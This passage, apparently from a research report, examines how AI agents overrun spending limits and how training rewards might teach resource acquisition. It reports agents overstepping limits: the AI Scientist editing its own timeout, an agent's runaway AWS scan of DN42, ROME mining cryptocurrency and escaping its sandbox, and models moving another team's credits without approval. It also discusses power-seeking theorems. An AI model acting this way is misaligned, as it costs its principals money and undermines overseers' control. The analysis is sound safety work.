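A cap's effectiveness also depends on who can change it. Anyone with the right billing permissions can lift a Google cap by hand, and it then stays inactive for the rest of the month unless someone raises the amount. Moving a project to another billing account removes its caps altogether. In the classifier example, the agent used the firm's own login, so it could presumably do either. A separate login without billing permissions would prevent both.

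Even where a cap applies, it takes effect late. Google says that enforcement is not instantaneous, finishes requests that have already begun, and bills the customer for the excess. It suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. The margin needed depends on how fast the agent can spend, because the excess is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for a similar cap on the Gemini API and mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in twenty minutes. At that rate, spending would exceed the cap by about $100.

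The delay can be far longer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS billing data can be 24 hours old, and AWS budget controls rely on that data. The record of an agent starting a machine appears within minutes. Restricting what a fast-spending agent can do, for example by blocking its account from starting large machines, is therefore more effective than monitoring its spending. This limits how fast spending can grow but doesn't cap the total.

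AWS announced monthly spending limits for projects in September 2026, initially for a limited number of customers. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, welcomes both companies' limits and argues that services that charge by use should have hard caps unless the customer opts out. A warning email is no help if it arrives at midnight and the spending continues until morning. Willison expects that most businesses would rather have their website return errors than get a surprise bill of over $10,000. This seems likely for a small firm, though a large online shop might well prefer the bill and opt out.

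### Agent products and published training environments

OpenAI's Codex can both state and enforce a token budget. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets*, describes a setting that gives a session a total budget and issues reminders as it runs down, by default at every tenth. A developer can give cheaper tokens a lower weight. If input tokens have a weight of 0.1, a prompt of 100,000 tokens uses 10,000 of the budget. Vaughan adds in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026) that sub-agents draw on the same total, so an agent cannot get a larger budget by creating them. When the budget runs out, the agent completes its current response, saves any unfinished files and stops.

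Codex also has a command, `/goal`, that keeps the agent working until a token budget runs out or the agent judges that it has reached its goal (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). An agent that never gives up will use the whole budget on an impossible goal, so the user should set a budget that they are willing to lose.

Docker, whose software packages and runs other programs, offers limits on the money, tokens and working time its own agent uses. According to Docker's *Budget*, a run that crosses a limit stops with a message naming that limit. The counters exist only in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero, even if the agent then resumes an old conversation. They also don't cover agents that run in another company's harness.

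These limits are generally optional. The Codex budget is off unless the user turns it on, and Docker's runs have no budget by default. On Anthropic's platform, a dollar cap cannot be added to a session that started without one. If a user accepts the defaults and doesn't mention money in the prompt, the agent has at most an implied budget.

Published training environments more often limit tokens or steps than money. Lamb and colleagues review earlier work and find that training without an external controller has mostly dealt with the length of a single response, often to a mathematics problem. One such method inserts special markers into the text as the model writes, showing how much of its token budget remains. DAPO, a widely used training recipe, sets one fixed length limit. The developers of Kimi K3 train a separate version for each of several effort levels, then train a single model to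 imitate them all. The *BAGEN* study by Lin and colleagues sets budgets in dollars, but the dollars are imaginary and the study mainly tests forecasting. An agent trained in environments like these may have had a lot of practice at writing less without ever having managed a cloud computing bill.

### The AI Scientist and its timeout

In an early and much-discussed case from 2024, an agent tried to extend its own time limit. The AI Scientist, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, used language models to propose ideas for machine-learning research, edit the code for the experiments, run them and write up the results, for about $15 a paper. In one run, the experiments took too long and reached a time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script launch itself endlessly.

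Sakana AI described both as ways the system tried to improve its chance of success, and recommended running it in an isolated environment. Some readers saw the behavior as an early example of an AI system seeking resources.

Someone who read the released code and prompts gave a more ordinary explanation. The prompts didn't mention the time limit, let alone tell the system to leave it alone. The screenshots showed an experiment stopping after 7,200 seconds, and the limit seemed to be inside `experiment.py`, the file the system was supposed to edit. A separate program ran that file, and in the released version the limit is in that program, which the system apparently cannot change. In the case of the script that launched itself, the prompt said that "we will run" a certain command after each edit, which a confused model could easily take to mean that its edit should run the command.

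This reply is convincing about what the system had reason to believe. A two-hour limit in a script may be a decision about how much computing the experiment should use, or just a number someone typed in to catch crashes, and the system could not tell which. But the evidence is incomplete, because the screenshots came from an earlier version of the code, which may have contained a comment about the limit.

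The case also fits awkwardly into the table because the time limit was unstated but enforced, and the agent could rewrite the enforcement. Sakana AI left the rule against changing the limit implied. The developers could have avoided the problem by stating that rule or by keeping the timer out of the agent's reach, and the released version does the latter.

### The DN42 scan

In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 trying to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the technology that connects the large networks of the internet. The job should have been very cheap. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account from the network members' side.

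On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so it could compile an index of the network. It explained that its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories. Its user had set a deadline for the following week, when the key to the user's AWS account would expire. When the administrators told it to follow the registration guide, it replied that it needed explicit permission from its user to write the code.

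The agent therefore had a deadline and at least one written restriction, but it seems to have had no spending limit. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that there was no cost ceiling and no step for a person to approve the spending. According to InfoQ, the AWS key allowed the agent to start anything.

The agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancing, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. It then submitted the same deployment template repeatedly, and each submission created another copy of the entire setup. The user noticed about a day later, when the charge appeared on their card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42's members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

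The case is weaker evidence that the agent seeks resources than the size of the bill suggests. Cross attributes most of the cost to the agent's retrying after deployment errors, although Cross's report mistakes Lan Tian for the user and may not be reliable on the details. If it is right, the agent made one extravagant plan, and the errors caused the user to be charged for it several times. Lan Tian also says that members of the network, annoyed by the scan, tried to waste the agent's tokens and outgoing traffic.

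The DN42 scan is much better evidence of how little an implied budget can restrain an agent. The user would surely have refused a bill of thousands of dollars, and the agent had some clues that the scan should be modest. According to Lan Tian's post, members who scan DN42 usually announce it first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate of requests, in line with the network's policies. Many of the machines on the network are small rented servers, for which 20 gigabits per second is far too fast. The agent asked about writing code, which it had a written restriction on, but there is no sign that it asked about money.

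A $50 limit in the prompt might have led the agent to make a smaller plan, if it was inclined to respect such limits. An AWS budget alert could have arrived up to a day late, after most of the money had been spent. InfoQ points out that a rule against large machines would have blocked the agent's first request. The user, however, concluded in a chat that "next time a better agent is needed."

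## Why reward for success alone can teach an agent to acquire resources

The DN42 user wanted a better agent, but an agent can get better at finishing tasks without getting more careful with money. Training that rewards only success might even make it less careful. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeds.
2. On some tasks, extra resources raise the chance of success.
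3. The training environment contains actions that obtain extra resources.
4. The agent tries those actions at least occasionally.
5. Nothing in the reward offsets what the resources cost.

If all five premises hold, training will tend to make resource acquisition more common in the environments where it helps. The more worrying conclusion, that the agent will look for extra resources wherever it works, also requires the habit to generalize from the training environments to new ones. A developer who doubts that it will generalize could accept the first conclusion and still expect the agent to behave well in the firm's cloud account, which it has never seen.

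### Four attempts with a budget of ten

Suppose an agent in training makes four attempts at a task with a budget of $10 for rented computing. Each attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, regardless of how much the agent spends. The average score is 0.75.

| Spending | Result | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | fails | 0 | −0.75 |
| $9 | succeeds | 1 | +0.25 |
| $14 | succeeds, over budget | 1 | +0.25 |
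| $20 | succeeds, over budget | 1 | +0.25 |

The $9 and $20 attempts receive the same score, so training favours both equally. It discourages only the cheapest attempt, which failed. Training can therefore teach the agent to spend more, even though spending itself earns no reward, because the successful attempts cost more.

To see the effect, suppose the four kinds of attempt were equally likely to begin with, and one update lowers the probability of the $6 attempt from 25 to 17.5 percent and raises each of the others to 27.5 percent. Average spending then rises from $12.25 to about $12.88, and the share of attempts that exceed the budget rises from 50 to 55 percent. If each probability changes in proportion to the advantage, the direction of the change in average spending depends on the sign of

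$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i C_i = \frac{(-0.75)(6) + (0.25)(9) + (0.25)(14) + (0.25)(20)}{4} \approx 1.56$$

where *C*ᵢ is what attempt *i* spent. This is the covariance between score and spending, which is positive when the attempts that spend more also tend to score more. If the $20 attempt had failed and the other three had succeeded, it would have been about −1.94, and the same reward would have made the agent thriftier. If all four had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero and training would have had no effect on spending either way.

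So far the example involves only overspending. Suppose instead that the firm's account held exactly $10 and the two most expensive attempts got the rest by opening free trial accounts with another provider. The scores and advantages would be the same, so training would make the agent more likely to open trial accounts.

### Does spending more lead to success?

Lamb and colleagues cite several recent models whose developers rewarded success but lowered the reward when the model used too many tokens. But the argument still applies to each resource that the reward ignores, so an agent penalized for using too many tokens can still learn to spend money on rented machines.

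There is fairly direct evidence that extra resources help on some tasks. Lamb and colleagues trained agents with budget penalties, then tested them on the same tasks under budgets of different sizes, counting every success, including those over budget. Success generally rose with average resource use, whether the resource was steps, tokens or API calls. Because the tasks were the same, differences in difficulty can't explain this.

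However, higher spending did not reliably improve results in Bai and colleagues' coding tests. A stuck agent spends a lot and then fails. Where this is the usual reason for high spending, the covariance between spending and success is negative, and rewarding success alone should reduce spending. The premise still holds because it is only about some tasks, but a developer can't assume that training on success will raise spending overall.

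### Using up a supply and acquiring more

Much of the evidence on spending concerns agents that use resources they already have. An agent that makes thirty API calls when ten would do is wasteful, but it hasn't acquired more resources. Its wastefulness might never lead it to open an account or borrow another team's machines.

In a small experiment described in *Learning When to Use Tools*, a report for a Stanford course, Srinivasan trained a neural network with about 6,000 parameters to answer simulated questions. If the network answered directly, it had a 90 percent chance of being right on easy questions, 50 percent on medium ones and 10 percent on hard ones. Calling the right tools first raised its chances to about 100 percent.

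When the reward depended on the answer and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent made 1.32 tool calls per question and got 99.7 percent right. An extra penalty of 0.05 per tool call reduced the average to 1.00 calls and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. At 0.10 per call, the agent stopped using tools on easy questions but kept using them on the others, and at 1.00 it stopped using them entirely.

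Srinivasan describes tools under the first reward as "free insurance". This seems right, although the agent was not calling tools at random. A hand-written policy that always chose the right tools made 1.30 calls per question, nearly the same number as the agent. The agent had learned to make every call that improved its chances, even slightly. In another version, the reward included a bonus for each useful call, and the agent made 8.1 calls per question to collect it. That version, unlike the four-attempt example, rewarded spending itself.

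None of these agents could obtain more tools, so the experiment supports the premise about uncharged costs but doesn't test acquisition. However, the training algorithm doesn't distinguish between using existing tools and acquiring more. It raises the probability of whatever the agent wrote in the better attempts, whether that was a call to a tool it already had or a request for a second account. Training can therefore reinforce acquisition only if the environment allows it and the agent tries it.

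A step limit can also penalize resource acquisition indirectly, because tasks such as opening an account take several turns and an agent that runs out of turns fails. This may be enough to prevent acquisition when the supplied resources are adequate. However, a step limit is a poor substitute for penalizing spending directly, because a single step can be very expensive.

Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* that reinforcement-learning agents typically do not use less computation as they improve at a task. They showed game-playing agents the cost of their computation and let them control when to use it. With the same computing budget for training, these agents did better on 75 percent of the Atari games tested and used a third as much computation on average.

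### Opportunity and exploration

Many training environments contain no resources for an agent to acquire. An agent solving a mathematics problem in a closed sandbox can write more tokens, but it can't rent a machine or open an account. If no action obtains resources, training can't reinforce acquiring them. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the argument describes most training so far.

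Developers increasingly train agents on the kind of work the agents will do later, with a command line, credentials and sometimes a network connection. An agent may also be able to do more in a sandbox than the sandbox's designers intended, as when the AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit.

An agent also has to acquire resources at least once before training can reinforce the behavior. If it does so in one attempt in a thousand, about 0.8 percent of groups of eight attempts will include a case, so a developer who runs 10,000 groups should expect about 80 that do. A language model's training text also influences what it tries. That text includes a great deal about cloud providers, free trials and borrowed passwords, so when a job runs out of memory, looking for a bigger machine may be one of the first things the model tries.

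The size of the effect depends on how the other attempts turn out. Suppose seven attempts fail for lack of compute and the eighth opens a trial account and succeeds. The eighth attempt's advantage is +0.875. If the other seven had succeeded with the compute supplied, its advantage would have been zero. Training therefore reinforces acquisition most on tasks the agent can rarely solve with the resources it has. A developer creates this situation by setting budgets too low for the task and neither enforcing them nor penalizing overruns.

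### Length bias in the training algorithm

Models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. Part of this growth may come from how the algorithm averages its updates, rather than from the model learning that more thinking brings more success, as this section's argument would predict.

GRPO's division by length reduces the per-token penalty for a long failure, but it also increases the per-token reward for a short success. If the spending in the four-attempt example were measured in thousands of tokens, the successes at 9,000 and 20,000 tokens would receive +0.028 and +0.0125 per thousand tokens. The bias therefore favours shorter successes and longer failures, and its overall effect depends on how often the model fails.

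*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, by training a small model on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. After the reward had nearly levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but grew much less under Dr. GRPO, which also produced substantially shorter wrong answers. The study found the same bias in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, even though the bias isn't part of the PPO formula.

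Other researchers disagree about how much this matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation by comparing two simpler training methods. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers, which suggests that the way training treats failures contributes to the growth. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as fairly small, because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm.

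Some increases in tokens may come from length bias rather than learned resource use. Length bias can't explain the whole increase, since some growth remained after the correction. It also has little to do with the use of machines or money, because the algorithm divides by tokens, not dollars. The agent that Lamb and colleagues trained on success alone often exceeded its budgets under Dr. GRPO, which rules out length bias as the cause. However, the untrained model often exceeded them too.

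### The power-seeking theorems

Some well-known mathematical results may seem to prove the argument's conclusion without experiments. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study agents that choose the best possible actions for a given reward, and examine what those actions have in common across many rewards.

In a small example, an agent at a fork can go left to room A, or right to a hallway that leads to rooms B and C. It must stay forever in the first room it enters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three rooms in six different orders. Room A has the highest reward in two of them, and B or C has it in the other four. An agent that cares only about its long-run reward should therefore go right in most cases, because that path keeps more options open.

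Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best achievable result over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\,V^*_R(s) - R(s)\,\right]$$

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from situation *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being there, because the agent can't control it. γ is the discount factor, and the fraction in front converts the total into a kind of average per step. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one room has a power of 1/2, and an agent free to choose between two rooms has a power of about 2/3 when future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

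"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, if the options one action leads to include a copy of the options another leads to, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and rearrange which situations get which rewards in every possible way, the action with more options is better in at least as many of these rearrangements as it is worse. One consequence is that agents maximizing their average reward tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single situation with no way out.

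The theorems make the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally, that the environment has finitely many situations, and that the agent can see which one it is in. They also weight every rearrangement of the reward equally, though developers choose rewards deliberately. The theorems describe the best policy for a reward but don't show that training would find it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimal action with a theorem about policies that fall only slightly short of the optimum, but nobody knows whether a trained language model comes that close on an open-ended task.

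Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents accumulate resources if they value the distant future almost as much as the present. In one of their examples, a move leads to a position with more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

An agent trained on success alone has one reward function, and finishing the task normally ends the episode. If the $50 in the firm's account is enough for a good classifier, a second account gives the agent more options but no more reward. The theorems make it less surprising that extra resources are useful for many goals, but the argument about training depends on extra resources helping with a particular task, which the theorems can't show.

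### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

One incident looks like a direct demonstration of the argument. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the development of ROME, an open-source agent for coding and other work with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money.

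The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts continued, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the team, the logs showed that the agent took these steps on its own initiative. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs, and had exceeded its permitted network access.

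No prompt called for mining, and the team says the tasks did not require it. This makes the incident alarming, but also a poor example for the argument. If mining didn't help with the tasks, attempts with mining should have succeeded no more often than attempts without it. They may have succeeded less often, since mining used up processors. A reward for success would then have reinforced mining only by accident, and such accidents should roughly cancel out.

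The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action serves some further goal and a side effect does not. Digital money could have been useful if the agent had planned to buy more computing with it, but the team mentions no such plan or purchase.

There are other possible explanations that don't require the agent to have learned this behavior from reward. The internet contains many descriptions of intruders who take over servers to mine cryptocurrency, so a model with a command line and powerful processors might repeat what it saw in earlier training. An agent could also start a miner by installing an infected software package, although the team described the agent as "proactively initiating" the steps, which suggests something more deliberate.

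Comparing how often the agent mined before and after reinforcement learning would help decide between these explanations, but the account gives no such figures. It does report that the violations had no clear pattern over time. If training had been reinforcing the mining, it should have become more frequent, so this is evidence against the argument, though weak, since a few alerts might not reveal a trend.

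The incident does support the premises about opportunity and exploration. The servers held something valuable, the sandbox failed to contain the agent, and the agent took advantage of this without anyone suggesting it. The incident also shows why an authorization limit should specify a purpose as well as an amount. The team had supplied the processors, so using them was not acquisition in itself, but nobody had authorized the agent to mine currency with them, and any currency it mined would have been a new resource.

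Afterwards, the team built training examples in which an ordinary task contains a temptation, such as changing a protected system file to finish a coding job faster, and paired them with safe solutions. Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the model's restrictions. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions, so the technical report is still the main evidence for what happened.

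### Does the habit carry over?

An agent that learns to open trial accounts in one sandbox might have learned a trick that works with one simulated provider, a rule about free trials, or a general tendency to get more of whatever it lacks. All three would earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour in the firm's account, especially if the firm had forbidden new accounts.

Developers also train models in other ways, including on examples of following instructions and respecting limits. This may suppress the habit before anyone uses the agent. Whether it does depends on which training has the stronger effect in a given situation, which we can't predict from the argument about reward alone.

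A good test would be to train two copies of a model in an environment where they can acquire resources, rewarding both for success but penalizing one for what it acquires, and then compare them in an unfamiliar environment. Two studies from 2026 each do part of this.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) follow the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. Its developers released many intermediate versions. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked results. The researchers gave 16 versions the same 76 written scenarios, and another language model judged whether each response showed the kind of reasoning theorists expect from power-seeking agents, such as evading shutdown or deceiving people.

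The share of such responses was 25 percent after the imitation stage and 38 percent after the preference stage. It reached 46 percent early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12 percent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 36 percent after imitation to 22 percent at the end.

The early peak is not very reliable. Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the two judging models agreed on only 55 percent of the responses at the peak. The later fall is much clearer, since the judging models agreed on 88 percent of the final version's responses. This fall is good evidence against the claim that rewarding correct answers always makes a model more inclined to seek power.

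The study is much weaker evidence against the argument about resources, because none of its six kinds of scenario tests resource acquisition and the model only wrote about what it would do. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that training on checked answers in mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources. If that training never reinforced acquisition, the model had no such habit to carry over.

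*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does test acquisition, but in models that had already been trained. Ten models were given seven simulated office tasks with a command line, and each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The agent can scale the service down or request more money, but it can also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline and can use an account with a larger quota that it hasn't been assigned.

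The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Three tasks, including the budget task but not the quota task, produced 85 percent of these cases. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found that models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Permission alone rarely led models to use a shortcut. They used a permitted one in about 8 percent of runs when it helped with the task and in about 0.5 percent when it didn't.

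This fits the training argument, which predicts that agents acquire resources when success depends on it and rarely otherwise. But the study doesn't show where the pattern came from. A model could also have picked it up from human writing, in which people under pressure often bend the rules to finish a job. The ten models differed in many ways besides their rewards, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

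In individual runs, two models responded differently to the same shortage. With the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 cut the service's costs as far as it safely could but was still 500 credits short. It took the 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, which would have scored zero under a success-only reward.

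A small follow-up used the two Gemini models and the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. With the official route blocked, the models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where the tool for transferring credits still solved the problem immediately.

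## How a budget enters the reward

The argument that success-only training teaches agents to acquire resources holds only if the reward is unaffected by their cost. A developer can change this by lowering the score when an attempt spends too much. Depending on the formula, the agent can learn to stay within a $10 budget, or to spend $14 whenever the extra $4 improves its chances of success enough.

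### Constrained decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The state and action determine how likely each next state is and how much reward the agent receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce.

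A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a standard textbook by Eitan Altman, keeps a second running total for cost. The aim is now to earn as much reward as possible while the expected cost stays within a bound:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le B$$

Here π is the policy, *R* the total reward, *C* the total cost and *B* the bound. Most training algorithms maximize a single number and have no direct way to impose the condition. The usual solution is to charge for cost at a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the price until spending fits the bound:

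$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - B\right)$$

In practice, the policy and the price change a little at a time. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the average cost *C̄* with the bound and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(\bar{C} - B)\right)$$

β sets the size of the adjustment. The four attempts in the earlier example spent $12.25 on average against a budget of $10. With β at 0.01, the price rises from zero to 0.0225 points per dollar. At that price the $9 success scores about 0.80 and the $20 success only 0.55, so training starts to prefer the cheaper one. If the agent goes on spending $12.25, the next update doubles the price. If average spending drops below $10, the price falls.

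Once the price settles, it measures how much the agent's success rate would rise if the bound were slightly looser. If raising the average budget by a dollar would raise the success rate by 2 percentage points, the settled price would be about 0.02. A settled price of zero means the agent would stay within the bound anyway.

### Why a bound on average cost is a weak limit

A policy that spends $11 in nine episodes out of ten and $1 in the tenth has an average cost of $10. It satisfies a $10 limit on average cost, although it exceeds a $10 per-episode budget 90 percent of the time.

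Such policies can be the best solution to the constrained problem. The firm's small, medium and large classifiers cost $12, $45 and $70 and save $200, $260 and $400. If the firm limits spending to $50 on each job, the agent does best by training the medium one. If the $50 limit applies only to average spending, the agent does better by choosing at random, with a 66 percent chance of the large classifier and a 34 percent chance of the small one. Average spending is then $50 and the average saving is $331. The agent exceeds $50 in about two jobs out of three and never trains the medium classifier.

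This also explains why no penalty per dollar made the medium plan the best choice earlier. At a penalty of about 3.45 per dollar, the small and large plans tie, and mixing them gives any average between the two.

*Green SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents cost and emit while they run, describes a similar jump. It compares a hard budget check with a soft penalty on cost, using a budget of half the workload's normal expected spending. Depending on the penalty's weight, the system either admitted only cheap work and completed little, or admitted everything and went over budget every time. No weight produced spending close to the budget, while the hard check kept overspending within its tolerance. The comparison covered only one workload, and the penalty was applied at run time instead of in training, but a penalty that doesn't depend on the budget would have the same problem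 in training.

Averages cause a further problem when the budget varies between episodes. Suppose half of the training episodes have a budget of $10 and half have a budget of $50, so the average budget is $30. An agent that spends $25 on every $10 job and $35 on every $50 job also averages $30. The $15 it leaves unspent on each $50 job offsets the $15 it overspends on each $10 job, but this doesn't benefit the firm that authorized only $10 if the unspent money belongs to another firm.

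### Separate limits for each budget

In a budgeted Markov decision process, the bound is an adjustable input. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) describes these processes as a tool for critical applications with safety constraints, where the "cost" is a measure of risk. Earlier methods could solve them only when the number of states was finite and the effects of every action were known. The paper introduces a method that handles continuous states and unknown effects, and tests it on simulated driving and spoken dialogue.

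The agent's state now includes how much of its budget remains, so a single policy can work with many budgets. A new budget changes only one of the policy's inputs. Lamb and colleagues borrow this idea by writing the total budget and the amount left into the agent's prompt.

A separate bound for each budget prevents the $50 jobs from paying for the $10 jobs. But Lamb and colleagues point out that budgeted processes still constrain expected cost, so the agent that alternates between $11 and $1 would still pass. Drawing on older work on the probability of bad events, they limit how often the agent overspends:

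$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left(C > b \mid \text{budget } b\right) \le \delta \;\text{ for every budget } b$$

δ is the share of attempts that may overspend. If δ is 5 percent, the agent may exceed the $10 budget in at most 5 percent of the attempts that have that budget, regardless of how well it keeps to the others. A single limit on the overall frequency would be looser. With six equally common budgets, an agent could exceed the tightest one in 30 percent of attempts, keep to the other five every time, and still have an overall rate of 5 percent.

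Each budget now has its own price Λ. It is a fixed charge for going over at all, rather than a charge per dollar, and the algorithm adjusts it according to how often the agent has recently gone over:

$$\Lambda_b \leftarrow \min\left(\Lambda_{\max},\; \max\left(0,\; \Lambda_b + \eta\,(\hat{p}_b - \delta)\right)\right)$$

*p̂* is the share of the latest attempts at budget *b* that overspent, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose δ is 5 percent and η is 0.5. If 45 percent of the $10 attempts overspend, the penalty for exceeding $10 rises by 0.2. If 1 percent of the $50 attempts overspend, the penalty for exceeding $50 falls by 0.02, unless it is already zero.

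This comes much closer to what a principal means by a limit, but the tolerance still applies across tasks, so an agent could overspend on all of the hardest 5 percent of tasks and meet the constraint. Lamb and colleagues also cap the charge at Λ_max, which they set to 1, or to 0.5 when they combine the charge with another penalty. Once the charge reaches this cap, further overspending can't raise it, so the agent may keep overspending more often than δ allows. Lamb and colleagues do not claim that their training satisfies the constraint.

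### Six reward formulas

Lamb and colleagues compare ten rewards that depend on the budget with one that doesn't. Six of the ten cover the main ideas. In the formulas below, *R* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *c* is spending divided by the budget, so an attempt that spends $14 on a $10 budget has *c* = 1.4. A bold **1** with a condition beneath it equals one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't.

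$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Trunc:}\quad & R_{\text{cut}} \\
\text{Gate:}\quad & R\,\mathbf{1}_{c \le 1} \\
\text{Gate-Neg:}\quad & R\,\mathbf{1}_{c \le 1} - \mathbf{1}_{c > 1} \\
\text{Linear-Mag:}\quad & R - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(1,\, \max(0,\, c-1)\right) \\
\text{Sigmoid-Gate:}\quad & R + 1 - 2\,\sigma\left(2\max(0,\, c-1)\right) \\
\text{Dual:}\quad & R - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(1,\, \max(0,\, c-1)\right) - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}_{c > 1}
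\end{aligned}$$

Trunc is the version with a cutoff, and *R*_cut is 1 if the agent completes the task before the harness stops it. Gate lets the attempt continue past the budget but gives no credit for a success that exceeds it. Gate-Neg scores every over-budget attempt −1, whether it succeeds or fails.

Linear-Mag deducts nothing up to the budget, then deducts in proportion to the excess, reaching a maximum of 0.5 at twice the budget. Lamb and colleagues adapted it from DAPO, a training recipe tested on mathematical reasoning. DAPO scores a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1, and deducts up to 1 point from a response that approaches or exceeds a fixed maximum length. The full deduction is therefore half the difference between the scores for right and wrong answers. Lamb and colleagues kept that ratio and did not tune it. The size of the overspending penalty relative to the reward for success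 thus comes from a rule about overlong answers to mathematics problems, which has no particular connection with how much a principal would mind an overspend.

The deduction depends on the fraction of the budget overspent, so the same dollar overspend lowers the score more when the budget is smaller. Going $1 over lowers the score by 0.05 on a $10 budget and by 0.01 on a $50 budget.

Sigmoid-Gate uses a smooth curve in place of the straight line. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The deduction is zero up to the budget, about 0.38 at 1.4 times the budget and 0.76 at twice the budget, and it approaches 1 as spending grows. (Despite the name, it is a deduction from the score and not a softer version of Gate.)

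Dual adds the learned charge Λ to the Linear-Mag deduction. The linear deduction depends only on how far a particular attempt went over budget, so on its own it would stay the same even if the agent exceeded a budget nearly every time. Λ depends on how often the agent overspends at a given budget, but alone it would deduct the same amount for a $10.50 attempt as for a $200 attempt.

### The four attempts under each reward

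For the earlier example of four attempts with a budget of $10, the table gives the advantage of each attempt under each reward, assuming that neither expensive attempt had finished its task when Trunc stopped it.

| Reward | $6, fails | $9, succeeds | $14, succeeds | $20, succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Trunc | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 (cut off) | −0.25 (cut off) |
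| Gate | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gate-Neg | +0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Linear-Mag | −0.575 | +0.425 | +0.225 | −0.075 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | −0.465 | +0.535 | +0.155 | −0.226 |
| Dual, highest Λ | −0.325 | +0.675 | −0.025 | −0.325 |

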